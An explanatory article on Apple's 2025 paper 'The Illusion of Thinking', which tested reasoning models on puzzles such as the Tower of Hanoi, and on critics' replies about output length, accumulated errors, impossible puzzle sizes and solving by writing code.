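# Apple's paper "The Illusion of Thinking" and the replies to it

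## What Apple tested and what it reported

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, is an Apple paper on the limits of AI models that write out long reasoning before they answer. The researchers gave these models four classic puzzles in increasing sizes. On every puzzle, the success rate fell to zero, or close to it, past a certain size. The researchers called this drop "accuracy collapse". They took it as a sign that the models may have reached a fundamental barrier, but critics replied that the tests had measured something else.

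"The Illusion of Thinking" is about large reasoning models ("reasoning models" for short; Apple abbreviates the term to LRMs), which were still new in mid-2025. A language model produces text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. A standard model starts its answer immediately, while a reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, in which it tries approaches, checks them and often starts again. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes chains of thought as "streams of synthetic text"; the text of a single chain is called a reasoning trace. Developers train models to do this largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. By mid-2025, OpenAI had o1 and o3, the Chinese company DeepSeek had R1, Anthropic had Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a "thinking"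 mode, and Google had Gemini Thinking. These models scored better than standard models on mathematics and programming tests, and some researchers considered them a large step towards more general AI.

The paper has six authors: Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh, Keivan Alizadeh, Maxwell Horton, Samy Bengio and Mehrdad Farajtabar. Shojaee did the work as an intern at Apple, and four of the six had already co-written *GSM-Symbolic*, a paper on the limits of language models in mathematics. The new paper came out in June 2025, a few days before Apple's yearly developer conference. MacRumors remarked on the timing in *Apple Research Questions AI Reasoning Models Just Days Before WWDC* (2025), since Apple was expected to give AI little attention at the event. Apple later revised the text, dropping the largest versions of two puzzles and adding an appendix that answers critics. NeurIPS, one of the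 main machine-learning conferences, accepted the paper as a poster for its December 2025 meeting. The proceedings version adds one more comparison, between the reasoning model QwQ-32B and the standard model Qwen2.5-32B.

### Why puzzles and not mathematics exams

Apple wanted to know why reasoning models scored better. The models might have been trained on more mathematics of the kind that tests contain, they might simply benefit from using many more tokens on each question, or reinforcement learning might have given them a real ability to reason. The researchers began by showing that mathematics tests cannot easily distinguish between these explanations.

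Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with their standard counterparts on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). They gave both kinds of model the same total number of tokens and measured pass@k, the share of problems on which at least one of k attempts is right. The two kinds performed about equally on MATH-500, but the reasoning models did better on AIME 2024 and had a larger advantage on AIME 2025. This could mean that long reasoning helps more on harder problems, or that the older questions had leaked into the training data, which would raise the standard models' scores too. Human contestants did better on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, while the models did worse, which Shojaee and colleagues read as a possible sign of leakage. This evidence is thin because it rests on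 two exams taken by different people, but it does show the problem that nobody can change an exam's difficulty while keeping everything else the same.

In a puzzle, the rules stay fixed while the problem size N grows, the prompt states everything the solver needs to know, and a program can check each step. Apple also listed freedom from leaked answers as an advantage, but the case for this is weaker. The Tower of Hanoi is a common exercise in programming courses, and Shojaee and colleagues grant in their appendix responding to critics that standard solutions to these puzzles probably exist in the training data.

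### The four puzzles

In the Tower of Hanoi, N disks of different sizes sit on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the whole stack to the third peg, taking one top disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This requires moving the other N − 1 disks to the middle peg, moving the largest disk to the third, and then moving the N − 1 disks on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so N disks take at least 2^N − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 255 for eight, and 1,023 for ten.

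Checker Jumping is played on a line of 2N + 1 squares, with N red checkers on the left, N blue ones on the right and one empty square between them. The two colours must change places. A checker may slide forward into the empty square or jump forward into it over one checker of the other colour, but it may never move backward. Every red checker has to pass every blue one, which takes N² jumps. Each of the 2N checkers must advance N + 1 squares, so together they advance 2N² + 2N squares. The jumps cover 2N² of those squares, which leaves 2N single slides. The solution therefore takes N² + 2N moves, or (N + 1)² − 1.

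River Crossing resembles the missionaries and cannibals puzzle. N actors and their N agents must cross from the left bank to the right in a boat that holds at most k people and cannot travel empty. No actor may be with another actor's agent, on a bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is there too (the agents fear that rivals will poach their clients). Apple set k at 2 for two or three pairs and at 3 for more. Critics later attacked this choice because it makes some sizes of the puzzle impossible to solve. Two pairs need five crossings and three pairs need eleven; beyond that, the number of crossings grows roughly in proportion to N.

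In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of lettered blocks, moving only the top block of a stack. Apple split N blocks between two stacks, left a third space empty, and asked for a single stack that interleaves the two. With four blocks, the start is A under B and C under D, and the goal is a stack that runs D, B, C, A from the bottom up. The shortest solution has seven moves, because A and B must both move out of D's way without blocking each other. Here too, the number of moves grows roughly linearly with N.

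### Models and scoring

Most of the experiments compare two matched pairs: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, the standard model from which DeepSeek built R1. Apple chose them because Anthropic and DeepSeek let users see the reasoning traces, which OpenAI did not. For tests that needed only the final answer, the researchers added OpenAI's o3-mini at two effort settings and a smaller model distilled from R1. Claude and the DeepSeek models had a budget of 64,000 tokens per reply, including their reasoning.

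Each prompt stated the rules, gave a small example of the answer format and then set the puzzle. The answer had to be a complete move list. The Tower of Hanoi example uses three disks and begins [1, 0, 2], [2, 0, 1], meaning that disk 1 moves from peg 0 to peg 2, then disk 2 moves from peg 0 to peg 1. The models also had to write out a full move list for every candidate solution they considered in their reasoning traces, which made the traces easy to analyse by program but also longer.

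A simulator then ran the answer move by move. For the Tower of Hanoi, it checked at each move that the pegs existed, that the source peg held a disk, that the named disk was on top, and that it would not land on a smaller one. After the last move, it compared the final position with the goal. Suppose a model writes [2, 0, 2] as its second move in the example above. Disk 1 is already on peg 2, so disk 2 would land on a smaller disk, and the simulator records a failure at move 2. The whole answer then counts as wrong, since the scoring gave no partial credit. Solutions that were longer than necessary still received full credit.

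The researchers report 25 samples per model at each puzzle size, after filtering out replies that ignored the requested format. That is enough to show a collapse but too few for fine distinctions, since a single answer shifts a score by four percentage points. A model that solves none of 25 could still have a true success rate as high as about 11% (at 95% confidence). The count cannot have been 25 everywhere, because 25 answers cannot produce some of the published rates, such as 44.1%.

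### Small, medium and large puzzles

Apple sorts its results into three regimes. On small puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used far fewer tokens. Apple writes in the abstract that the standard models outperformed the reasoning models, but in the body it more cautiously calls their performance "comparable to, or even better" than that of the reasoning models. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large puzzles, both kinds failed, though the reasoning models began failing at somewhat larger sizes. Giving the standard models the same total number of tokens as the reasoning models, and so more attempts, did not change this pattern.

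The size that counts as large differs greatly from one puzzle to the next.

| Puzzle | N counts | Shortest solution | Size at which reasoning models fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | disks | 2^N − 1 moves | about 8 (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | checkers of each colour | (N + 1)² − 1 moves | 4 (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | actor-agent pairs | roughly linear in N | 3 (11 moves) |
| Blocks World | blocks | roughly linear in N | about 30, for DeepSeek-R1 |

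These thresholds are approximate, and accuracy falls toward some of them more gradually than the word "collapse" suggests. On the Tower of Hanoi the fall is steep. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, reads Apple's chart as showing Claude at a little under 80% with seven disks and almost nothing with eight. DeepSeek-R1 still solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles but failed at nine. On Blocks World, R1 was already down to 44.1% at four blocks, so the threshold of 30 blocks marks the end of a long decline.

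The number of moves does not explain the order of the puzzles in the table. Claude solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, yet failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had few examples to learn from, because River Crossing with more than two pairs is rare on the web. If so, the size at which a model fails depends on how familiar the puzzle is as well as how complex it is. The researchers accept this and say they use complexity mainly to track how a model performs as a single puzzle gets harder, not to compare puzzles.

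Apple's researchers also reported two findings as surprising. Near the point where their accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, even though they had much of their token budget left. Giving the models a solution procedure in the prompt did not help.

### Inside the reasoning traces

Because the simulator can check any move list, Apple could also check the candidate solutions that a model writes before its final answer. The researchers did this for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using a program that extracted every move list from each reasoning trace and recorded its position in the trace and whether it was correct.

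On easy puzzles the correct solution tended to come early, and Claude then went on to write down wrong ones. Researchers call this "overthinking", since the extra text costs tokens and gains nothing. On puzzles of middling size the order was reversed, with wrong attempts first and the correct one late. On large puzzles no correct solution turned up anywhere in the trace. For the Tower of Hanoi, the chance that a candidate was right fell or wavered in the course of the working with up to three disks, rose a little with four to seven, and stayed near zero from eight upwards. (The conference version draws the first line at four disks.)

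The first of these patterns, the decline on easy puzzles, is probably due in part to how the program handled repeated answers. When the same move list occurred several times in a trace, the program kept only the first occurrence. If a model found the right answer at once and then confirmed it five times, the program recorded one early success and ignored the repeats. Any list it recorded later had to be different, and on a tiny puzzle a different list is usually wrong. The filter has no such effect on large puzzles, where there were no correct lists to remove.

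Still, a trace that Apple prints for the two-disk Tower of Hanoi does show overthinking. Claude wrote down the correct three moves at its first attempt, then went over the same solution six more times, by the count in Apple's margin notes. Claude twice stopped at the prompt's description of the goal, which it quoted as listing only disk 1 on the last peg, and wrote that this looked like a typo. If the quotation is accurate, some of the double-checking was a reasonable response to an error in the prompt.

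### A failure with two pairs

Apple also prints a trace for River Crossing with N = 2 and a boat that holds two. The prompt already contained a solution, because Apple had included a move list for two actors and two agents to show the format, and that list happens to solve the puzzle. The table shows that list beside Claude's answer. Lowercase letters stand for actors and capitals for agents, so A1 is the agent of a1.

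| Crossing | Prompt's example: in the boat | Right bank afterwards | Claude's answer: in the boat | Right bank afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, over | A2, a2 | A2, a2 | A1, a1 | A1, a1 |
| 2, back | A2 | a2 | A1 | a1 |
| 3, over | A1, A2 | A1, A2, a2 | A2, a2 | A2, a1, a2 |
| 4, back | A1 | A2, a2 | A2 | a1, a2 |
| 5, over | A1, a1 | everyone | A1, A2 | everyone |

The first two crossings are the same in both, apart from the numbering of the pairs. The third crossing in Claude's answer breaks the rule because it puts A2 on the right bank with a1 while a1's own agent is still on the left. Apple's margin note mistakenly places the violation on the left bank, but the positions listed in the trace show it on the right. If the two agents had crossed together at that point, as in the prompt's example, the remaining crossings would have worked.

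Claude had earlier tried the opening in which a1 and A1 cross and A1 returns, but rejected it because it thought a2 was now with A1 and without A2. In fact, A2 was on the same bank. Claude made the same mistake about the mirror-image opening and a similar one about sending both actors first. All three openings were sound. Claude then went back to one of them and missed the one real breach. After the fifth crossing, it wrote "Perfect!" and declared every requirement met.

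The model failed to apply one rule correctly to four people on two banks. Output length cannot explain this failure, since the whole solution is five moves long, and finding it doesn't take a deep search. Apple picked this single trace as an illustration, and its puzzle is smaller than the size at which the models fail at River Crossing. The trace shows a kind of error but not how common it was.

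### What Apple concluded

Shojaee and colleagues conclude that their results "suggest that current approaches may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". They hedge this claim with "suggest" and "may be", but elsewhere in the same conclusion they state without hedging that the models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds".

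The researchers admit considerable limitations. The puzzles are "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks" and may not represent problems that require knowledge of the world. The researchers could use the closed models only through the companies' interfaces, so they could not examine what happened inside them. Their method also requires problems in which a simulator can check every step, and these are rare outside puzzles. These limitations don't change the finding that these models failed on these puzzles, but they matter for the paper's broader claim about "current approaches", which it bases on four puzzles and a handful of models from early 2025.

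Shojaee and colleagues also softened the wording of their abstract. The version on Apple's research page ends with "crucial questions about their true reasoning capabilities", but the revised paper omits "crucial" and "true".

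## Whether the failures come from output length, accumulated errors or impossible puzzles

The models that Apple tested wrote longer reasoning traces as the puzzles grew, then shorter ones near the point where their accuracy collapsed. Shojaee and colleagues saw this in most of their experiments with DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. The drop was most pronounced for o3-mini and milder for Claude. The researchers took the drop as a sign of a "fundamental scaling limitation", since the models had room to think longer but didn't.

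Others read the same drop more favourably. The Decoder, a technology news site, quotes Lawrence Chan of the AI evaluation organisation METR, who thinks the models recognise that they would have to carry out thousands of error-prone steps and look for an alternative. Chan calls this "evidence of good judgment on the part of the models". The length of the traces can't show which reading is right, because a model that can't solve a puzzle and a model that sensibly declines to work through it would both write less. Asking why the answers were wrong is more useful. Critics suggested that the answers were too long to write, that small errors piled up over long move lists, and that some puzzles had no solution. Apple responded to all three points in an appendix to the revised paper.

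### Output length

The best-known version of the output-length objection appears in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short comment dated 10 June 2025. Alex Lawsen, who worked on AI governance at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote it with Claude Opus, an Anthropic model. The first version named "C. Opus, Anthropic" as lead author. Lawsen later removed the name because the preprint server does not accept AI authors, but still credits Claude with most of the writing.

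The comment went viral, and many people took it for a serious rebuttal. The trade publication RCR Wireless, in *Anthropic fires back*, first presented it as Anthropic's own reply to Apple and later added a correction. Lawsen then explained that it was a joke, "intended as obvious satire." Kellogg's *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral* quotes Lawsen's account that a researcher told him conference reviewers regularly see submissions of about this quality. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, complained that people kept circulating the comment as if it were real.

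The comment makes some correct points, even if it was written as a joke. The largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles needed more tokens than the models could produce, and some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. Apple has since removed both sets of puzzles. The comment is much weaker on why the models failed at Tower of Hanoi with eight disks.

Lawsen used OpenAI's tokenizer to estimate that one move, such as [1, 0, 2], takes about 10 tokens. An answer for N disks therefore takes about 10 × (2^N − 1) tokens, plus a little for the surrounding text.

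| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one move list | Share of a 64,000-token budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |

By this estimate, at most 12 disks fit. Even that is generous, because the prompt also asked for complete move lists in the reasoning. A model that followed this instruction would write the list at least twice, which would take about 82,000 tokens for 12 disks. Apple dropped the sizes above 12 from the revised paper but kept 12.

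At eight disks, though, a model could write out the whole solution 25 times within its budget. Marcus, in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, called the objection a "partial truth" because 255 moves are well within the length limit, though he thought Apple should have dealt with that limit. Shojaee and colleagues agree and add that the first wrong move usually comes early, whereas a model that simply ran out of room would have gone wrong at the end of its list. The first wrong move comes around move 40 or 50 with eight disks, and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten.

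Lawsen's first version avoided this problem by mistake. Its estimate was based on a model rewriting the whole list of moves so far after each move, so that M moves take 10 × (1 + 2 + … + M) tokens, or 5M(M + 1). For seven disks this gives 81,280 tokens, which exceeds the budget. The limit would then be six or seven disks, very close to where the models began to fail. Readers pointed out that the models do not do this and that they go straight to the final list on large puzzles. Lawsen corrected the estimate and moved the old one to an appendix. According to a footnote, the mistaken assumption came from a human who had read a draft, and Claude's original text had assumed linear growth.

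In his corrected comment, Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes "well before these theoretical limits". He now argues that the models choose to stop early, perhaps because they misjudge how much they can write. He cites a line that a Twitter user found in a model's output: "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Some models clearly did abbreviate. But a model that only abbreviated would leave a list of correct moves that breaks off, whereas Apple describes incorrect moves early in the list. Measuring how much abbreviation mattered would require separate counts of the lists that broke off and the lists that contained an illegal move, but neither Lawsen nor Apple's reply to critics gives them. A model may also have cut its reasoning short and then written a long answer carelessly, in which case both sides would be partly right.

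Asking for shorter answers is a more direct way to test whether output length causes the failures. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time. Each prompt started from the current position and asked for a fixed number of further moves. They ran ten trials at each size from three to ten disks, and Gemini still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did even worse. They struggled from four disks onward, and in most trials they kept making legal moves back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

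This is considerable evidence against the output-length explanation, although the comparison is rough. The researchers compared Gemini's results with Apple's results for Claude and DeepSeek-R1, which they had to estimate from charts. They also found that token use fell on the largest towers, even though no single reply had to be long. However, they warn that this is partly because a trial ends at the first mistake, so a trial with an early mistake uses fewer tokens.

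### Accumulated errors

Solving the puzzle in instalments doesn't prevent errors from accumulating, since the model still has to get all 255 moves right. Suppose a model has the same probability p of making each move correctly, provided that all earlier moves were correct. Its chance of making M correct moves in a row is then p^M. Since Apple gave no partial credit, p^M is also the expected success rate.

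DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles. Solving p^255 = 0.182 gives p ≈ 0.993, or roughly one mistake every 150 moves. With this value, the formula predicts these success rates for other sizes.

| Disks | Moves | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 81% |
| 6 | 63 | 66% |
| 7 | 127 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 18% (used to find p) |
| 9 | 511 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1% |

Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so if the error rate per move is small and steady, each disk roughly squares the success rate. This can look like a sudden collapse. If the true success rate were 3%, all 25 answers in a batch would be wrong more than 40% of the time. R1's failure at nine disks is about what we would expect from its score at eight, and a new barrier isn't needed to explain it.

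Lawsen includes a version of this formula that counts tokens instead of moves. With 99.99% accuracy per token, a 10,000-token answer would be entirely correct less than 37% of the time. He rejects the argument on the grounds that models can recognise their own limits and adapt.

Claude's results fit the formula badly. Its success rate fell from a little under 80% at seven disks to almost nothing at eight. If its accuracy per move had stayed constant, the rate would have been about 64% at eight and 41% at nine. Claude must have made far more mistakes per move on the larger tower, or stopped working through it properly. Shorter reasoning may have contributed, but it is at best a partial explanation, because Claude's thinking tokens dropped less than o3-mini's.

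Apple's own case against accumulated errors rests largely on a different test. A language model normally picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities it has calculated, but at temperature zero it always takes the most probable token. Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero to see whether unlucky picks had caused the collapse. R1 collapsed at eight disks instead of nine in Tower of Hanoi, and at four blocks in Blocks World, a size at which it had solved 44.1% of the puzzles with random sampling. They concluded that random sampling was not the main cause and even helped a little.

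The test shows that R1 can fail without unlucky picks, but it doesn't rule out accumulated errors. A model can also rank a wrong move highest, and at temperature zero it will then make that mistake every time. Repeated runs on the same puzzle also produce nearly the same answer, so a score of zero at eight disks amounts to little more than one failed attempt, which is unsurprising for a model that fails more than 80% of its attempts with random sampling.

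The early position of the first errors is good evidence against a shortage of tokens but not against accumulated errors, because a constant error rate also predicts early errors. At R1's rate, half of all attempts at a long list would go wrong within about 104 moves, however long the list was. With ten disks, that is a tenth of the way through, where Apple found the typical first error.

Shojaee and colleagues also find it inconsistent that models sometimes fail before move 50 with 12 disks yet get past move 100 with 10. At R1's error rate, about 28% of attempts would fail in the first 50 moves and about 51% would get past move 100, at either size, so both outcomes should be common. Reasoning models also got further on average than standard models before their first error, but the position of that error varied more, which Apple took as a sign of instability. A constant error rate would produce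 this pattern too, because the spread of the first error's position would be about as large as its average, so a model that gets further would also vary more.

Apple's argument is much stronger for the short puzzles, which were difficult at every move and whose length had little to do with the failures. At R1's per-move accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi, a model would solve an 11-move puzzle about 93% of the time and a 24-move puzzle about 85% of the time. Yet the reasoning models failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, and Checker Jumping with four checkers of each colour, which takes 24. If a model succeeds in none of 25 attempts, its per-move accuracy is probably below about 0.82 in River Crossing and 0.91 in Checker Jumping.

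Lawsen offers a plausible reason why puzzles with shorter solutions can be harder. In the Tower of Hanoi, a simple rule determines each move, so producing a long solution mostly means writing it out. In Blocks World, the solver has many possible moves to choose from. Shojaee and colleagues reply that this matters little at the small sizes where the models failed, since an 11-move River Crossing solution involves a far smaller search than a 255-move Tower of Hanoi solution. River Crossing with three pairs does have a small search space. Six people and a boat, each on one of two banks, can be arranged in only 128 ways, and many of those break the rules. But someone who knows the rule for the Tower of Hanoi doesn't need to search, so the size of its search space is a poor guide to its difficulty.

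Lawsen also noticed that Apple's Blocks World prompt asked for the "minimum sequence of moves", while the simulator accepted any valid solution. Finding a nearly shortest solution is easy, but finding the shortest is much harder in general. A model that followed the instruction may have wasted effort on a requirement that Apple did not check. The prompt printed in Apple's revised paper no longer contains the word "minimum".

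### Impossible puzzles

The first version of Apple's paper included River Crossing puzzles with six or more actor-agent pairs, which have no solution when the boat holds three people. According to Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, a boat for two can handle up to three pairs, a boat for three up to five, and a boat for four any number. With four seats, two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, repeating these trips until everyone is across. Every actor stays with their own agent throughout, so nobody breaks the puzzle's rule.

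It is not entirely clear what boat capacity Apple used for puzzles with six or more pairs. The main text gave a capacity of three for everything above three pairs, but an appendix in the first version tied that capacity to puzzles with five pairs or fewer, and some readers inferred that Apple had used a larger boat beyond that. In Apple's reply to critics, Shojaee and colleagues write that "further experiments" showed the puzzle changing considerably from six pairs, where the best boat capacity is four, and that this makes it less suitable for testing planning. They now report only sizes below six, but they do not say which capacity they had used before or admit that any puzzle was impossible.

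If Apple did use a three-person boat, the zeros on River Crossing puzzles too large to solve with it are meaningless. Lawsen also claims that models got zero for correctly recognising that these puzzles had no solution, but he gives no example of a model doing so. Apple's format filter may have excluded replies that simply declared a puzzle impossible from the score.

Most of Apple's River Crossing result holds without the impossible sizes, because the models had already failed at three pairs. The three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves with Apple's two-person boat, and Claude typically made its first error by the fourth move. This is Apple's strongest answer to the objection, and Lawsen's comment doesn't address it.

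However, not every reasoning model fails at three pairs. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable versions of River Crossing, with boats for two to four people and between 2 and 100 pairs, and ran each version ten times. Gemini had little trouble with the puzzles that used a two-person boat, the size Apple used for three pairs. It may have remembered the answer, since the three-pair puzzle is the old jealous husbands puzzle with different characters. Even so, if there were a fundamental barrier at this size, Gemini should have failed too.

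Gemini also reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. Repeating the two trips described above gets everyone across in 197 crossings, so this is less impressive than it sounds, but it shows that the model could write nearly 200 correct moves in a row when the pattern was simple. At R1's per-move accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi, a list that long would be fully correct only about 27% of the time.

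The hardest versions had four or five pairs and a boat for three. Five pairs is the most that such a boat can handle, and Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggest that very few sequences of moves work so close to the limit. They also describe larger groups in the same boat as having more solutions, which contradicts their own rule. Gemini used the most tokens on the four- and five-pair puzzles and had its lowest success rates there, whereas the models Apple tested had cut their reasoning short as they neared the point where their accuracy collapsed.

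## Whether the models can follow a known procedure

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple added a solution algorithm to the usual prompt, so that the models only had to carry out its steps. They expected this to improve accuracy, since finding a solution should take far more computation than following one. But accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi did not improve, and it still collapsed at roughly the same number of disks. Critics objected that the models had probably memorised this algorithm already. The researchers therefore added a test on Checker Jumping to the revised paper, and again found no meaningful improvement. They concluded that the models have trouble carrying out logical steps as well as finding solutions.

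### The Hanoi algorithm

Apple's Hanoi algorithm is recursive, which means it applies itself to smaller and smaller towers until it has only one disk to move. The table shows how it solves the puzzle with three disks, listing the disks on each peg from the bottom up.

| Move | Part of the procedure | Disk | From, to | Peg 0 | Peg 1 | Peg 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two smaller disks to peg 1 | 1 | 0 to 2 | 3, 2 | – | 1 |
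| 2 | | 2 | 0 to 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | | 1 | 2 to 1 | 3 | 2, 1 | – |
| 4 | Largest disk to peg 2 | 3 | 0 to 2 | – | 2, 1 | 3 |
| 5 | Two smaller disks to peg 2 | 1 | 1 to 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | | 2 | 1 to 2 | 1 | – | 3, 2 |
| 7 | | 1 | 0 to 2 | – | – | 3, 2, 1 |

In the three-disk Tower of Hanoi, moves 1 to 3 and moves 5 to 7 both follow the procedure for moving two disks. With eight disks, the procedure is nested eight levels deep, and a model that works through it in writing has to keep track of which nested tasks it has finished.

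Another version of the procedure, which Apple didn't test, requires remembering less. Disk 1 makes every other move and always travels in the same direction. In the table, it goes from peg 0 to 2 to 1 and back to 0; with an even number of disks, it goes the other way. Each move in between is the only legal one that doesn't involve disk 1. Someone who can see the pegs and knows the last move can therefore solve a tower of any height.

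The models almost certainly knew the recursive algorithm already, so supplying it should make little difference, whatever the reason for their failures. The test makes it unlikely that the models failed at eight disks because they lacked a method. But it can't distinguish an inability to follow procedures from a small chance of error at each move, because a copy of the algorithm doesn't prevent such errors.

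*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) offers evidence that slips cause the failures. The researchers asked models for the first moves of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi solution, and shuffled the disk labels so that a memorised move list would be useless. Accuracy collapsed as the number of requested moves grew, and the decline fitted a formula for small random errors that accumulate. They also gave models detailed pseudocode for picking the numbers with the largest sum from a list without picking two neighbours. Accuracy again fell along the expected curve as the lists grew longer. The good fit shows that accumulated slips are enough to produce a collapse, but it doesn't explain why the models slip.

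### The Checker Jumping algorithm

The Checker Jumping test was supposed to answer the objection about memorised algorithms, but the algorithm Apple supplied is a backtracking search with no rule for choosing the right move. It goes along the board from left to right, tries to move each checker one or two squares forward, and backs up whenever it gets stuck.

In any position, at most one red and one blue checker can move, so the solver never has more than two options. But a wrong choice may not lead to a dead end until several moves later. With four checkers of each colour, the algorithm starts by sliding all four red checkers one square to the right. Nothing can move after that, and the solver has to go back and change the second move. A solver following this algorithm still has to discover the solution by searching, so Shojaee and colleagues are wrong to describe this test as "requiring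 only execution rather than problem-solving and solution discovery".

A direct rule does exist for Checker Jumping. The colours take turns, starting with red, and make 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1 moves in a row, which adds up to the required 24. Since only one checker of each colour can move at any point, this rule settles every move. Putting it in the prompt would have tested whether the models can follow an unfamiliar procedure. *LEAD* (2026) uses a similar design, giving the optimal strategy for both Hanoi and Checker Jumping in its prompts and requiring the model to write down the position after every move. This makes it possible to tell a badly chosen move from a wrongly recorded position.

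### Writing a program instead

Some critics thought the models should have been allowed to write a program. Lawsen asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 for a function in the programming language Lua that prints the solution for 15 disks. Writing out all 32,767 moves would take about 328,000 tokens by his estimate, but the models needed fewer than 5,000 for their answers. Lawsen reports "very high accuracy" without giving scores for each model, and admits in a footnote that he couldn't afford enough trials for solid statistics.

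Writing code for fifteen disks is no harder than for three, because the same few lines solve any number. Lawsen's prompt also names the Tower of Hanoi, while Apple's prompts only describe it, so a model could answer Lawsen's by recalling a textbook program. The result is good evidence that the models know the algorithm, but little evidence of how they would do on unfamiliar puzzles.

Apple's researchers also argue, in their reply to critics, that letting models run such familiar programs would reveal nothing about the models' understanding. They compare a model that does this to a student who wants to use software in an exam that tests integration by hand. They also cite the Chinese room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook.

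The Chinese room is an awkward example for Apple because the person in the room follows written rules step by step, as the models had to do in the supplied-algorithm test. If a person can do this perfectly without understanding, then a model's occasional mistakes in doing it don't show that the model lacks understanding.

Gary Marcus drew a different lesson from the success with code. When a model solves a puzzle by writing a program, the actual work is done by a symbolic system, which applies explicit rules exactly. Marcus sees this as support for combining neural networks with symbolic methods. That is a reasonable conclusion about how to build reliable systems, and most of Apple's critics could accept it, since they too wanted the models to have tools.

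Shojaee and colleagues also ask how a model that can't reliably carry out steps could be expected to write complex code. Song, Yue and Zhang (2025) partly answer this in *Thinking Isn’t an Illusion*. They tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and their standard counterparts on all four of Apple's puzzles, with five runs at each size. The table shows how many Hanoi runs DeepSeek-R1 solved.

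| Method | 5 disks | 7 disks | 9 disks | 13 disks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the move list directly | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Writes a program and works through it itself | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Writes the list over up to five replies, with notes | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Writes a program, which Python runs | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

R1 could write a correct program for 13 disks but failed at nine when it had to work through a program itself. The other three models also solved every Hanoi puzzle when Python ran their programs. So a model that fails to list 511 moves correctly can still write code that produces the list, at least when the code is this familiar.

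Results on the other puzzles are mixed. With Python, both reasoning models solved Blocks World in every run up to 13 blocks, while the standard models succeeded in only one or two runs out of five. On Checker Jumping, every model failed in every run with every method, even with three checkers of each colour. This is odd because the three-checker solution has 15 moves, with at most two options at each move, and a simple search program would find it almost instantly. Either the models wrote faulty programs or something in the set-up misled all of them. If the programs were faulty, Apple was right to suspect that success with code depends on the puzzle being familiar.

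The River Crossing scores are hard to believe. R1 with Python scored four out of five at every size up to 13 pairs, and Song and colleagues write that they kept Apple's boat sizes. But Apple's largest boat holds three, which is too small to get more than five pairs across, so either they used a bigger boat or their checker accepted invalid solutions. They also claim that reasoning models with tools consistently beat standard ones, but that isn't true of their own results. With Python, all four models had perfect scores on Hanoi and zeros on Checker Jumping. With the note-taking method, standard Qwen 3 solved the seven-block puzzle in all five runs and its reasoning version in none.

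Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, argue that the models Apple tested had an "agentic gap", meaning they could reason but had no means to act. Their evidence is three chat sessions about River Crossing. Without tools, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini failed with five pairs and a boat for three, and declared some solvable puzzles "logically impossible". This weakens Lawsen's suggestion that Apple penalised models for recognising impossible puzzles, since a model may also call a puzzle impossible when it has merely failed to solve it.

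Using Python, both o4-mini and the standard model GPT-4o solved puzzles with up to five pairs. They usually wrote a breadth-first search, which checks every position reachable in one crossing, then in two, and so on. With 20 pairs and a boat for four, that search becomes too large. GPT-4o ran a flawed plan and returned an invalid solution. o4-mini also started with a flawed plan, but it simulated it, detected the failure and switched to a method that works.

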